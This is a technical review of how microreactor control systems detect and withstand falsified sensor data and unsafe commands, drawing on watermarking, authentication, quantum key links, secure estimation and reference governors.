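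Sundaram and colleagues added the method to a proportional-integral controller, the type of power control loop described in the first section, on a simulated small modular reactor. They expect fission batteries to run steadily most of the time, so they chose changing conditions for the demonstration. They aimed to show that the hidden data did not affect operation, that pattern-recognition programs could not find them, and that the controller could use them to recover falsified readings. But the noise was also simulated. Real instruments round, filter and compress their readings, any of which could erase a signal hidden below the noise. A microreactor with few sensors also has fewer weak patterns in which to hide a signal.

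CERIAS, Purdue's centre for information security, says that nobody can reverse-engineer the method, and bases this claim on the one-time pad. A one-time pad is a random key that is as long as the message and used only once. It provably keeps the message's content secret from anyone without the key. The proof doesn't cover whether an intruder can notice that something is hidden, or falsify the readings without disturbing what is hidden. Both depend on the plant's noise and on how the program links the record to the readings.

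Li and colleagues defended their earlier proposal on different grounds, arguing that state-sponsored attackers can eventually get past secret keys, whereas a defence that chooses its signals at random has no fixed steps to follow. But the defender has to know those random choices to check the readings, so the choices are themselves a secret key. Guessing a modern 128-bit key would take about 10³⁸ attempts, and theft is a much more realistic danger for either kind of secret.

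### Noise that the plant supplies itself

A reactor also produces its own random signals. Fissions occur at random, so the neutron count fluctuates even at constant power, and electronics and flowing coolant add more fluctuations. Dynamic noise analysis checks whether these fluctuations have their usual size and frequencies, without requiring extra rod movement. Theos and colleagues include it in PUR-1's digital twin to flag abnormal patterns, which may come from interference or a faulty sensor.

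The useful frequencies can be high. In a reactor running at steady power, one part of the neutron noise dies away at a rate of roughly β/Λ, where Λ is the average time between neutron generations without the delayed neutrons. Li and colleagues used β = 0.007 and Λ = 32 microseconds for a model of Iran's Bushehr reactor, which gives a rate of about 219 per second, or 35 hertz. An instrument would need to take more than 70 readings a second to capture this part of the noise. Data recorded once a second, as in the PUR-1 studies, can show only slower fluctuations.

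Noise analysis should work best on crude forgeries that are too smooth or have the wrong frequencies. A replay of recorded readings contains real noise, so its statistics look right. The controller could search its records for an exact repetition, since real noise almost never repeats, but an intruder could defeat that search by adding a little fresh noise. *Secure networked control systems against replay attacks without injecting authentication noise* (2015) proposes looking for changes in the frequency spectrum of the noise on the communication channel between controller and plant, and demonstrates this on a numerical example.

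*A Control-Theoretic Approach to Detecting and Distinguishing Replay Attacks from Other Anomalies* (Zhao and Smidts, 2020) addresses the separate problem of telling a replay from a broken sensor in a nuclear plant. Weerakkody and colleagues describe a test that runs a simulated plant with the same watermark and checks whether its output correlates with the measured output. They cite research in which this test distinguished attacks from faults. If the controller also keeps a record of past watermarks, it can look for them in current measurements, which should help distinguish a replay from a sensor fault.

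| Cause | Echo of current watermark | Echo of an old watermark | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor with a constant offset | Present | Absent | Normal |
| Sensor stuck at one value | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Replay | Absent | Present | Normal |
| Readings invented from a model | Absent | Absent | Whatever the attacker adds |
| Covert attack | Present | Absent | Normal |

The delay between the original watermark and its reappearance in the replayed signal would show when the intruder made the recording. The covert attack in the last row is again the weak point, because it leaves the same traces as a healthy sensor.

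### Signed messages

Cryptography offers a more direct way to protect a reading on its way to the controller. The sender and receiver share a secret key. The sender uses it to calculate a short code from the message, called a message authentication code, and sends both. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ. An intruder without the key cannot produce a valid code for a changed reading. The message also contains the time or a serial number, so the receiver can reject an old reading that is sent again with its valid code.

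For data in transit, message authentication is a much stronger defence than a watermark. It stops replays and covert attacks over a network without disturbing the plant or waiting for statistics to build up, and it causes almost no false alarms. An intruder who cannot forge a message cannot subtract anything from the readings.

A signature proves only that a holder of the key sent the value and that nobody has changed it since, not that the reading was accurate when it was signed. Weerakkody and colleagues describe someone heating a temperature sensor locally, so that it correctly signs a misleading reading. Dahm and colleagues note that most field sensors in nuclear plants are analogue. These sensors cannot sign anything, so the protection starts only where other equipment digitizes their signals. In their own experiments, Dahm and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot reach the sensors,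 and they know of no publicly reported incident that began with an attack on them.

A watermark can expose some false readings that a signature cannot. If malicious software in a sensor invents its readings, they will carry valid signatures but lack the response to the current watermark. *On Minimal Tests of Sensor Veracity for Dynamic Watermarking-Based Defense*, by Satchidanandan and Kumar, studies plants in which some of the sensors report false measurements. Local heating of a sensor is harder to expose because the sensor still responds to the watermark but reads too high. Only a comparison with other sensors or the heat balance would reveal the error.

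In *A Switching Multiplicative Watermarking Scheme for Detection of Stealthy Cyber-Attacks*, Ferrari and Teixeira (2020) combine features of both methods. They pass each sensor's output through a secret filter before transmission, which they liken to authentication with weak cryptographic guarantees. The filter doesn't require the rods to move, but like a signature, it cannot correct a reading that was already false when it entered.

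### A quantum-secured link

Two distant sites need to agree on secret keys. Today they usually rely on mathematical problems too hard for ordinary computers but which a large quantum computer could solve. Gkouliaras, Theos and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstration of Quantum-Secure Communications in a Nuclear Reactor*, tried an alternative at PUR-1 with equipment from Toshiba.

In quantum key distribution, one site sends single particles of light to another through an optical fibre, each carrying a random bit. Measuring a particle disturbs it, so an eavesdropper causes errors that the two sites can detect when they compare a sample of their bits. They discard the bits that an eavesdropper might know and use the rest as a key.

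The team used such keys to encrypt 2,000 reactor signals in real time. With a one-time pad, the system could encrypt all 2,000 over up to 82 kilometres of fibre, or a core set of 68 over up to 135 kilometres. With AES, a standard cipher that uses far less key but whose security rests on computational difficulty, the range for all 2,000 signals was 140 kilometres. At 54 kilometres, the link produced 320,000 secret bits a second, with errors in 3.8 per cent of the bits before correction. Sending 2,000 values a second at 64 bits each would use 128,000 of those secret bits. The surplus can go into a reserve, which the team says could keep the link secure for several hours if key generation failed.

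Distance is the main limit because fibre absorbs light. At a typical loss of 0.2 decibels per kilometre, about 8 per cent of the light survives 54 kilometres and only 0.16 per cent survives 140. Many of the towns and mines that might buy a microreactor are farther than that from a monitoring centre, and some have no fibre. Post-quantum cryptography, which relies on mathematical problems thought to be hard even for quantum computers, runs on ordinary equipment over any distance.

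Encrypting the link at PUR-1 prevents an outsider from reading the signals, but it doesn't detect readings that were false before they were encrypted. A one-time pad alone doesn't prevent changes in transit either, because flipping a bit of the encrypted message flips the same bit of the decrypted reading. The two sites therefore still need to authenticate their messages, including those they exchange while making the key. The experiment shows that strong encryption can keep up with a working reactor, which makes it harder for an intruder who cannot read the signals to learn how the plant behaves or record data for a replay.

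### An insider who holds the secret

Each of these methods weakens or fails once someone inside the organization has its secret.

| Method | What the insider needs | What the insider can then do |
|---|---|---|
| Physical watermark | The key of the random-number generator | Predict the watermark and simulate readings with the right echo |
| Moving target | The secret sequence | Subtract an attack's effects from all the readings |
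| Covert cognizance | The hiding places and the code | Write a false record that matches the false readings |
| Noise analysis | No secret, only the test and samples of real noise | Add realistic noise to false data |
| Message authentication | The shared key | Sign false readings |
| Quantum-secured link | Access to the equipment at either end | Change readings before encryption or after decryption |

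An insider may be able to predict the watermark without stealing the secret used to generate it. Weerakkody and colleagues show that if a simple generator produces the watermark, someone with the plant model and past data can estimate earlier watermarks, use them to work out the generator's settings and predict all later ones. There may be as few as 2³² possibilities to search, about 4 billion, which a computer can do easily. They recommend a generator designed for cryptography, whose past output doesn't reveal its future output.

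The other precaution is to keep any one person from holding all the secrets. The sensor can sign its readings with a private key that never leaves its hardware, while the controller checks the signatures with a different key that cannot create them. Someone who broke into the controller could not then forge readings from the sensor. The person who maintains the watermark generator should have no access to the signing keys, so that an insider would need an accomplice to defeat both. In a fleet of factory-built reactors, each unit also needs its own secrets, or a single theft would expose every reactor.

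## How can the controller carry on when readings are false?

Most alarms are false, so a controller cannot shut the reactor down at every one. But if it ignored them all, it would act on whatever reading it received. It has several possible responses between these extremes.

| Response | What it requires | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the sensor | Enough other sensors that respond to the same quantity | The controller keeps the false reading and discards a true one |
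| Replace the reading with a calculated value | A model and true readings of related quantities | Errors in the model or the other readings carry over |
| Reduce power | Working rods or drums | Customers get less electricity |
| Shut down | Working rods or drums, and cooling | Customers lose their supply |

The first two require the controller to know which reading is false. The rules that Dahm and colleagues wrote for PUR-1 can sometimes identify it. The last two work even when the controller knows only that something is wrong, because inserting an absorber lowers power whatever the instruments show.

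### How many false sensors are too many?

Suppose five thermometers measure the same coolant, which is close to 300 °C, and an intruder controls two of them. The readings are 299, 300, 301, 340 and 341 °C. Their average is 316 °C, but their median, the middle value, is 301 °C. Raising the two false readings further, even to 3,000 °C, would not change the median.

If the intruder also changes the 301 °C reading to 340 °C, the median becomes 340 °C. The controller would then accept the false temperature and might discard the two thermometers that still work. It could detect that the five readings disagree, but not which group is correct.

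In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) proved that the controller of a linear plant can recover the plant's state despite any q false sensors only if it has more than 2q sensors in total. Recovery is therefore impossible in general once half or more of the sensors are false.

Having enough sensors is necessary but not sufficient, because the sensors must also respond to the right things. With the matrices A and C from the plant model, the full condition is

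|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ … ∪ supp(CA^(T−1)z)| > 2q, for every z ≠ 0

Here z is any possible error in the estimated state, and supp lists the sensors whose readings that error would change, immediately or within T time steps. Every possible error must change the readings of more than 2q sensors, which means the controller must still be able to work out the state after losing any 2q of its sensors. Engineers call the ability to work out the state from sensor readings observability.

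The factor of two comes from the possibility of a tie. Suppose states a and b would produce different readings at only four sensors. The plant is in state a, and an intruder changes two of the four readings to their values for state b. Two readings now match only a, two match only b, and the rest match both. Either state would mean two false readings, so the controller cannot calculate from the readings which state is real.

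A plant with hundreds of sensors may still be unable to correct one false reading. If it has two flow meters and nothing else responds to flow, the controller cannot tell which meter is wrong when they disagree. The plant's physics can help, because a change in flow alters the coolant temperature a little later. The controller can then use the thermometers as extra flow sensors, provided that its model relates flow to temperature correctly.

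The proof assumes an exact model without noise and an intruder who always controls the same set of sensors. Fawzi and colleagues defend the second assumption by arguing that taking over a sensor takes much longer than estimating the state. The number q is also an assumption, because no instrument measures how many sensors an intruder controls, and one compromised network switch can falsify readings from several sensors at once.

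Finding the false sensors by testing every combination can take a great deal of computing. The research reactor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology uses about 75 sensors when it changes power, and there are more than 17 million ways to choose five of them. Fawzi and colleagues avoid this search by borrowing a method from compressed sensing, which reconstructs signals from few measurements. They minimize the sum of the absolute differences between readings and predictions. For five thermometers measuring one temperature, this gives the median reading. The method is fast, but it may correct fewer false sensors than a full search.

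The search grows if the intruder can also alter commands, because the commands the motors receive may then differ from those the controller sent. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (Showkatbakhsh, Shoukry and colleagues, 2019) presents an estimator for this case and describes the problem as intrinsically combinatorial.

Fawzi and colleagues show that a controller can combine an estimator that withstands false sensor readings with any standard control law that uses the estimated state. A reactor could therefore keep its usual power control law and feed it the estimate instead of the raw readings.

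### Calculating a reading from the others

A virtual sensor is a program that calculates a quantity from other measurements. In the earlier example, a 10-megawatt core warms its coolant by 20 °C. If the controller rejects the outlet thermometer's reading and the inlet thermometer reads 280 °C, it can use the calculated outlet temperature of 300 °C instead. If the power value is wrong by 9.2 per cent, the average difference between PUR-1 and its digital twin, the calculated outlet temperature is wrong by only 1.8 °C.

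A controller that calculates the outlet temperature from the heat balance can no longer use that balance to check the inlet thermometer. The calculated value always satisfies the balance, so the residual is zero whatever the thermometer reads. If the inlet reading then drifts, the calculated outlet temperature drifts with it without triggering an alarm. The controller should therefore record which values it has calculated and leave them out of its consistency checks.

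Theos and colleagues found that virtual sensors trained on old or simulated data become unreliable when the plant moves outside the conditions in that data, so engineers have to test them against new measurements and sometimes retrain them. The team also had false readings with an ordinary cause. The ultrasonic sensor that measures the auxiliary rod's position at PUR-1 picked up reflections from nearby objects and occasionally gave wild values, so the team repositioned it and smoothed its readings with a moving average. Smoothing reduces brief errors like these but does not correct a reading that stays wrong.

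### A control system that repairs itself

In *Self-Healing Control of Nuclear Power Plants Under False Data Injection Attacks*, Yoo, Mohler and Zhang (2024) combined detection, replacement and a backup in one system. They tested it on a simulator of a generic pressurized-water reactor, with false data aimed at the water level in a steam generator. A steam generator uses hot reactor coolant to boil a separate supply of water for the turbine. With too little water, it removes too little heat from the coolant, and with too much, it can send droplets into the turbine.

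The system has three components:

1. An autoencoder detects the false data.
2. At the level of the single device, the controller keeps regulating the water with a value that an autoencoder infers from the plant's signals.
3. If device-level control is unavailable, another controller that is not under attack steers the plant back to a safe state. Reinforcement learning supplies its actions.

The third component is the most original because it doesn't need the compromised controller. A plant's systems affect each other, so the component can use a different actuator instead. Changing reactor power, for example, also changes how fast the water boils away. But this works only if the plant has another actuator with enough influence, which a microreactor with a few control drums and no steam generator may not have.

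Yoo and colleagues report that the system returned the plant to normal operation under various false data injections. Returning to normal is a weaker result than holding the level steady throughout, because the reactor can trip if the level strays too far before it recovers. The tests also focused on one variable in a large simulated plant.

Both repairs start only after the detector raises an alarm, so if it misses a slow drift, the controller would keep using the false level. A false input to an autoencoder can also distort the inferred value meant to replace it. Designers can reduce this distortion by withholding the suspect reading and training the network to fill the gap. The network is also a possible target, like the learned models in Yockey's tests.

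### Recovering the true reading

Covert cognizance, Purdue's hidden record in the sensor noise, offers another way to replace a false value. Sundaram and colleagues tried this data recovery in simulation. They aim to use it to reach 100 per cent availability, meaning the reactor would keep supplying power even during a cyberattack.

Recovery of this kind could work even if an intruder has falsified more than half of the visible readings. The limit of Fawzi and colleagues applies to a controller with no other information, but a controller with an intact hidden record does not have to decide by majority.

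But a hidden signal weaker than the noise carries little information. In the earlier example with two thermometers, reading one hidden plus or minus sign took 42 minutes. Eight such signs can distinguish 256 temperatures, but reading them from that pair would take more than five and a half hours. More sensors or a stronger hidden signal would shorten the time. The method therefore looks better suited to reconstructing what happened, or to steady operation, than to an accident that develops within a minute.

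### What happens when the data stop

A controller that rejects a reading is in much the same position as one that never received it, so research on lost data shows how long a controller can continue without measurements. Lost data is easier to handle, though, because the controller knows at once that a message is missing.

The digital twin at PUR-1 uses a Kalman filter, an algorithm that estimates quantities along with their uncertainty. In normal operation, each new measurement corrects its estimates of the neutron population and of the fission products that release delayed neutrons. When data stop arriving, Theos and colleagues use the reactor model alone to update the estimates. An ordinary control loop can use these estimates in place of the missing measurements.

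The team also combined predictive control with moving-horizon estimation, which estimates the reactor's recent behavior by finding the best fit to both the model and the measurements that arrived. The controller uses this estimate to plan the auxiliary rod's movements. The team tested this controller and an ordinary feedback loop during bursts of lost data while the power setpoint changed.

Lost data is hard to handle during a setpoint change. If an ordinary loop keeps using its last reading, the error stays constant, the term that adds up past errors keeps growing, and the motor keeps moving the rod. If its model is right, a predictive controller with an estimator can calculate that power is already rising and stop the rod in time. In a separate comparison with recorded data from startup to shutdown, the model's neutron population differed from the measured one by 6.89 per cent on average.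 Mistakes in such trials also matter less at PUR-1 because its licensed power is low, which Vasili and colleagues give as 10 kilowatts of heat.

A remote controller can send several future commands at once, which the plant stores and carries out if the next message fails to arrive. In the scheme of *Bandwidth reduction methods for packetized MPC over lossy networks* (2026), when no message arrives from the plant, the controller has to estimate the plant's state, assuming that all its own messages got through. If any were lost, it is predicting the response to commands that the plant never received.

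*A Robust Model Predictive Control Method for Networked Control Systems* (2025) adds a small controller at the plant. The remote controller sends it planned commands, the plant's expected behavior and instructions for correcting deviations, so the plant can still respond to local measurements when communication is interrupted. Messages that take longer than a fixed maximum count as lost. One simulated example is a chemical reactor, which changes slowly enough to allow for long delays.

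### How an estimate gets worse

Without measurements, the filter updates its uncertainty P by

P(k+1) = A·P(k)·Aᵀ + Q

where Q is the uncertainty that the model adds at each step. If the plant tends to return to balance by itself, old errors fade and P levels off. If it doesn't, P keeps growing.

The table below gives two examples for a reactor whose power does not tend to return to a fixed level. In the first, the estimate starts with a typical error of 0.2 per cent of full power, and each second adds an independent random error of 0.1 per cent. In the second, the model's multiplication factor k is too low by 0.00001. This error repeats in every neutron generation, which lasts about 0.08 seconds on average.

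| Time without measurements | Typical error from random disturbances | Rise in true power above the estimate if k is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 10 minutes | 2.5% | 8% |
| 1 hour | 6% | 57% |

A constant error in the model does more damage in the long run than random errors, which partly cancel. In most power reactors, temperature feedback would limit the error in k. If reactivity falls by 0.00002 for each degree of warming, half a degree would cancel an error of 0.00001. The feedback that makes a microreactor self-regulating therefore also makes it easier to run from estimates. PUR-1 gets much less help from this effect because its power is so low.

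The controller needs a time limit for running from estimates because their uncertainty eventually exceeds the safety margin. Suppose power must stay below 105 per cent and the designer wants a margin of three standard deviations. With the random errors in the table, a reactor at full power could run from estimates for about four and a half minutes. If the controller first lowered power to 85 per cent, the limit would rise to about 74 minutes. This would give it more time to find a working sensor or reach a person, while customers still get most of their electricity.

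These limits allow only for the disturbances in the model, so they don't cover a new, undetected fault. In the NAMAC test described earlier, the fuel passed its temperature limit less than 54 seconds after a pump began to slow. A controller running on estimates at the time would have kept calculating a safe temperature. A limit of several minutes is defensible only if the protection system has its own accurate sensors and can still trip the reactor.

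False readings are also a risk when data returns after a gap. The filter weighs each new reading against the uncertainty in its own estimate, so after an hour without data it replaces that estimate almost entirely with the first reading it receives. Its alarm threshold has also widened. With measurement noise of 0.5 per cent and the 5 per cent false-alarm rate that Theos and colleagues give as an example, the filter would normally flag a reading about 1 percentage point from its prediction. After an hour without data, it would accept one almost 12 points away. The controller should therefore wait for several independent sensors to agree before it returns to normal operation.

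### Making a false reading do less harm

All the responses described so far begin with an alarm, which a stealthy attack is designed to avoid. *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (Huisman, Lefeber and colleagues, 2025) instead redesigns the controller so that undetected false data can affect the plant less.

The method relies on the fact that different controllers can give the same commands in normal operation. Suppose a controller regulates coolant temperature using the average of two thermometers. If an intruder can reach only the first thermometer and raises its reading by 10 °C, the average rises by 5 °C. A controller that weights the first thermometer by 0.1 and the second by 0.9 would behave identically when both are right, but the false reading would mislead it by only 1 °C.

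The second controller is noisier because it relies mostly on one thermometer. If both thermometers have equal and independent noise, the weighted value is about 28 per cent noisier than the plain average. Huisman and colleagues likewise preserve the controller's behaviour only when the plant has no disturbances or attacks, so the choice between versions also affects how the plant responds to ordinary noise.

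To compare versions, they calculate the reachable set, which contains every state an attacker could bring about while keeping the residual below the alarm threshold. The exact set is hard to compute, so they enclose it in an ellipsoid and search for the controller that gives the smallest volume. They assume the attacker knows the plant, controller and detector completely but cannot alter the commands. The untouched sensors must also provide enough information to keep the estimation error bounded.

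The team demonstrated the method in a simulation of the four-tank process used in several earlier studies. For a reactor, it may be better to minimize the largest hidden change in the quantities that have safety limits, rather than the ellipsoid's volume. An ellipsoid with a small volume can still be long in one direction, and if that direction is fuel temperature, the attacker could make a large hidden change in it.

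Limits applied at the control motors can also reduce the harm from false readings. *Simulation and Mitigation of False Data Injection Cyberattacks* (El-Genk and Schriener, 2025) simulated a space reactor that generates 134 kilowatts of electricity. False data during startup made the control drums add too much or too little reactivity, which caused spikes in power and temperature. A programmable controller that regulates the drum motors reduced these effects and shortened the recovery after the attack ended. The reactor has three independent cooling loops, which also gave it more reserve than a simpler design. The motor controller provides this protection only if the intruder cannot reprogram it.

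### When to shut down

If too few trustworthy sensors remain, or the time limit on estimates runs out, the controller can shut the reactor down. Passive cooling makes shutdown a much better fallback because the reactor can then stay safe without instruments, provided the rods or drums have moved into their shutdown positions and the cooling works as designed.

Shutting down is still harmful where the reactor is the main source of power. If a licensed operator needs two days to reach the site and restart the reactor, one false shutdown a month would mean losing 24 days of electricity a year. In a cold climate, a town that also relies on the reactor for heat could be in danger well before the operator arrived.

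An intruder may want the reactor to shut down, for example to cut power to a hospital or a military base. Damaging the core requires an attacker to understand the plant and hide the false data, but forcing a shutdown may only require sending obviously false readings and letting the controller respond as designed. The more readily a reactor shuts down, the easier this attack becomes, and an attacker who can repeat it can keep the site without power.

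Adjusting the alarm threshold can't remove this conflict, but a designer can have the controller try other responses before shutdown. When control sensors disagree, the controller might first discard a reading, then lower the power and call for help, and only then shut down the reactor. A true measurement beyond a safety limit should still trip the reactor at once, through the separate protection system. Batteries or diesel generators for the most important customers would also help, because they make a forced shutdown less harmful and so less attractive to an attacker.

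## How can a controller refuse or change an operator's command?

A controller can refuse an unsafe command, carry out part of it, or reverse its effects once the plant has begun to respond. Reactors have had simple equipment for this for decades. Recent proposals also limit remote sites to a short, fixed list of commands and add software that predicts a command's effect before passing it on.

### Machines that already limit operators

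The simplest limit is an interlock, which blocks an action while some condition holds. For example, an interlock may prevent an operator from withdrawing control rods while power is above 103 per cent, or from opening the valve to a low-pressure cooling system while the reactor is at high pressure. It compares a current reading with a fixed number and does not predict how the reading will change, so it would still let an operator withdraw rods at 102 per cent when power was rising quickly.

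An automatic trip reverses the effects of an operator's command. If an operator raises power too far, the protection system inserts the control rods, whatever the operator wants. IEEE 603, the U.S. engineering standard for reactor safety systems, requires a protective action to run to completion once started, and allows only a deliberate operator action to return the system to normal.

Suppose emergency pumps start when coolant pressure falls below a limit. As they raise the pressure, the signal that started them disappears. Without the completion rule, the pumps could stop, let the pressure fall and start again. The rule also protects against tampering, because a false "normal" reading cannot cancel a trip that has already begun.

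IEEE 279, the predecessor of IEEE 603, already defined a protection system's job as including both the start and the completion of the protective action (NRC, 1999). *Automatic Termination of a Protective Action* (Heil, 1986) describes a dispute during the vote on the 1980 edition of IEEE 603. Some engineers asked whether the requirement for deliberate operator action meant a safety system could never stop automatically, so the committee clarified the text.

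German pressurized-water reactors have a further layer, the limitation system, between control and protection. It acts when a quantity has left its normal range but has not reached the trip limit. It can block rod withdrawal, drive rods in, or drop a few selected rods to cut power quickly, and its signals take priority over both the control loops and the operator's manual commands. For example, if one of several feedwater pumps fails at full power, the limitation system can reduce power to a level the remaining pumps can support. The plant then keeps supplying electricity, whereas a simpler design might have tripped. This would be valuable at a remote site where nobody is present to restart the reactor.

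### What the operator keeps

The same rules preserve the operator's authority to start a protective action by hand. *Manual Initiation of Protective Actions*, a guide from the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission, the predecessor of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), recommends that manual initiation depend on as little equipment as possible. It also recommends that no single failure in the manual, automatic or shared parts prevent the action from starting. Once started by hand, the action must also run to completion.

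IEEE 603 allows operators to intervene in a protective action, but only deliberately. The rules therefore make a shutdown easy to start by hand but hard to stop or undo.

Two failures at the Salem plant in New Jersey show why manual initiation matters. According to the NRC's *Issue 75*, Salem Unit 1 failed to trip automatically on 22 and 25 February 1983, because neither of its two trip breakers opened when the signal arrived. The relays that should have opened them were badly worn because of poor maintenance. Operators tripped the reactor by hand both times. Their switch worked because it did not depend on those relays alone. It also energized a second coil in each breaker, which the automatic signal did not use at the time.

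### Five classes of remote operation

At a reactor with no staff on site, any operator commands come from elsewhere. *Proposed Classifications of Remote Operations for Nuclear Reactors* (Oncken, Chwasz et al., 2025), an Idaho National Laboratory study, sorts remote operations into five classes by how much of the plant the remote centre can control. Each class includes everything in the classes before it.

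| Class | What the remote centre can do | Verdict under current US rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monitor the plant | Already in use |
| 2 | Send allowlisted commands | May be practical |
| 3 | Control individual equipment with no effect on safety, such as a turbine valve | May be practical |
| 4 | Control equipment that affects safety indirectly, which may include the rod or drum drives | Likely infeasible |
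| 5 | Control safety equipment directly, such as the protection system and emergency cooling | Likely infeasible |

Security is the main reason for the verdict on classes 4 and 5. Equipment at the remote centre and the whole communication path between the two sites would need protection similar to that of the equipment being controlled. Oncken and colleagues expect this to be extremely expensive, if it is possible at all. They also see little reason to want class 5, because safety systems are already largely automatic and a remote command might arrive too late in an emergency.

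These classes also apply when no person is involved. Oncken and colleagues treat a reactor as remotely operated if its autonomous controller runs partly on computers elsewhere. The July 2026 demonstration at Purdue's research reactor used computers in Idaho and Virginia to move an auxiliary rod. A commercial reactor that controlled its main rods this way would probably fall into class 4, even without a remote operator. Keeping the controller's computers on site avoids this classification.

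### A short list of orders

An allowlisted command starts a program that engineers have tested and stored at the reactor. The remote operator might select 80, 90 or 100 per cent power. The control system checks that the order is safe in the reactor's current condition before the local program moves the rods. This lets a class 2 reactor follow demand without giving the remote centre direct control of the rods, which class 4 allows.

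Oncken and colleagues give four examples of functions the allowlist could include: changing the power setpoint, switching between following demand and following a schedule, starting the reactor, and carrying out a planned shutdown. They doubt that it could include operating a single valve, because the designer would have to show that moving the valve was safe in every possible state of the plant. Each program must also be able to abandon an order partway through if it can no longer complete it safely. In the scheme of Naranjo de Candido and colleagues, the allowlist has only one entry, because the monitoring room can only order a full shutdown.

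In the example design, the remote operator signs in through firewalls and two intermediate computers to reach a workstation at the reactor. The workstation sends the order to a small industrial controller that enforces the list. Separate, optically isolated electrical channels, one for each function, connect this controller to the plant's control system, with no digital network connection from the controller onward. The control system checks the signal again and starts the corresponding program.

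A channel for an on-off order might carry 0 volts for "off" and 24 volts for "on". A channel for a power setpoint might carry a current between 4 and 20 milliamperes. If 4 milliamperes means 50 per cent power and 20 means 100 per cent, then 12 means 75 per cent. An order for 110 per cent would need 23.2 milliamperes, which the receiver can reject as out of range. An intruder who took over the sending equipment could change the current, but could not use the channel to install a program or reach another device.

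The precedent for this design is the AP1000, a large Westinghouse reactor already in operation. Its ordinary control system sends on-off signals through isolated channels to equipment that the safety system also controls. A logic chip ranks the commands, so if the control system sends a valve a command to close and the safety system sends it a command to open, the valve opens.

Oncken and colleagues suggest three further protections. Three controllers could receive each order, and the plant would act only if two agreed. This guards against one faulty or compromised controller, but not against a false order that an intruder enters before the signal splits between the controllers. A physical key switch could prevent anyone from reprogramming the equipment remotely. Finally, local control could take priority over remote orders.

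Under this local override, if a remote order drives the plant outside its defined limits, local control reverses the order and corrects the plant. If local and remote orders differ, the local order takes precedence. When staff are on site, this rule gives them authority over remote operators. At an unstaffed site, the local controller is a machine, so the rule gives it authority over every human operator. The controller could then reverse a correct remote order because of a false local reading.

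An unstaffed class 2 reactor also has nobody to press the trip button. The planned shutdown on the allowlist is separate from the trip, and the remote centre has no connection to the protection system. If the trip breakers stuck, as they did at Salem, a planned shutdown could still use the rod motors, provided they worked, to drive the rods in, but this would take longer than a trip. A remote trip button would restore the operator's traditional authority, but a direct connection to the protection system would move the plant into class 5.

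### The command filter

Checking an order against the reactor's current condition is easy when the list contains three power levels. If the operator may request any setpoint, the controller needs a general method. A command filter, which control engineers call a reference governor, calculates how much of the request it can accept:

accepted setpoint = old setpoint + k × (requested setpoint − old setpoint)

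Here k is a fraction from 0 to 1, unrelated to the multiplication factor of the chain reaction. The filter accepts the whole request if k is 1, holds the old setpoint if k is 0, and otherwise accepts part of the change. It chooses the largest k for which a linear model, like the one used for residuals, predicts that the plant will stay within its limits.

The filter starts from the plant's current state, holds the proposed setpoint constant, and calculates each quantity that has limits, step by step, over a long enough period. The setpoint is admissible if every value stays within its limits. A simple way to find k is to repeatedly test the middle of the remaining range and discard half, which narrows k to within 0.001 after ten tests.

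Suppose that power is at 90 per cent, the operator asks for 110 per cent, and the limit is 102 per cent. If power settles at the setpoint without overshooting, then

90 + k × (110 − 90) ≤ 102

so k = 0.6 and the accepted setpoint is 102 per cent. At the next step the old setpoint is 102, so k is 0 and the filter goes no further.

A real plant needs more margin. If power overshoots each change by a tenth, the limit applies to the peak of 90 + 22k, so k falls to 0.55 and the accepted setpoint to 100.9 per cent. If there is no overshoot but the prediction may be wrong by 2 points, the filter must aim for 100 per cent, which gives k = 0.5. An inaccurate model therefore makes the filter refuse more of the operator's order, even when the order is safe.

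The filter is added to the existing controllers without changing them. It adjusts the setpoint they receive, and the ordinary power loop still moves the rods. An operator can therefore switch the filter off and keep running the plant.

### Argonne's simulated reactor

In *Design of a Supervisory Control System for Autonomous Operation of Advanced Reactors*, Dave, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested such a filter at Argonne National Laboratory on a simulated reactor that produces 320 megawatts of heat. Molten salt cools its core and passes the heat to a second salt loop. Ordinary controllers regulated the reactor's power and the salt temperatures at the core inlet and outlet, but nothing regulated the temperatures in the second loop.

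The team reduced power from 100 to 60 per cent at 5 percentage points a minute. Without the filter, the core temperatures stayed within 1 °C of their targets. In the second loop, the salt entering the heat exchanger cooled by about 2.2 °C and the salt leaving it warmed by about 6.0 °C. These changes are small, but temperature affects how fast salt corrodes metal, and a reactor that adjusts its power to follow demand would go through them repeatedly.

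The team then set a minimum of 428.23 °C for the salt entering the heat exchanger and repeated the power reduction with the filter on. About 347 seconds into the simulation, the filter stopped the reduction while the salt was still above the minimum. The salt temperature kept falling, because changes in reactor power take time to reach the second loop, and settled close to the minimum. An interlock that waited for the temperature to reach 428.23 °C would therefore have acted too late. At 700 seconds, the team lowered the minimum by 0.25 °C, and the filter allowed power to fall further before stopping the reduction again.

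In another run, the team added random noise to the measurements, up to about 0.5 °C for the temperatures, or nearly a quarter of the whole 2.2 °C change. The filter stopped the power reduction earlier to keep even the noisy readings within the limit. Better sensors, or relying more on the smoothed readings, would have let the filter allow more of the ordered reduction.

The filter used a simple linear model, while its commands went to a much more detailed simulation. This is a fairer test than using one model for both, but the linear model was fitted to 22 runs of the same detailed simulation. The test therefore does not show how well the filter would work on a real plant that differed from both.

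A small error in a filter's model can make the filter fail. *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025) used the same kind of filter on the same simulated reactor design. The filter's model slightly underpredicted the temperature response while power was changing, so the filter accepted a command that broke a limit in the detailed simulation.

One remedy is to test each setpoint against many possible disturbances. *CPU- and GPU-Based Parallelization of the Robust Reference Governor* (2025) explains that this may take thousands of scenarios, too many for one processor core to calculate in real time, and argues that parallel processors are fast enough.

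An earlier Argonne study extended the method to several setpoints at once. With a single k, a limit that affects one setpoint holds back all of them equally. Dave, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Numerical Demonstration of Multiple Actuator Constraint Enforcement Algorithm*, instead chose the admissible combination closest to the request,

minimize (v − r)ᵀ Q (v − r)

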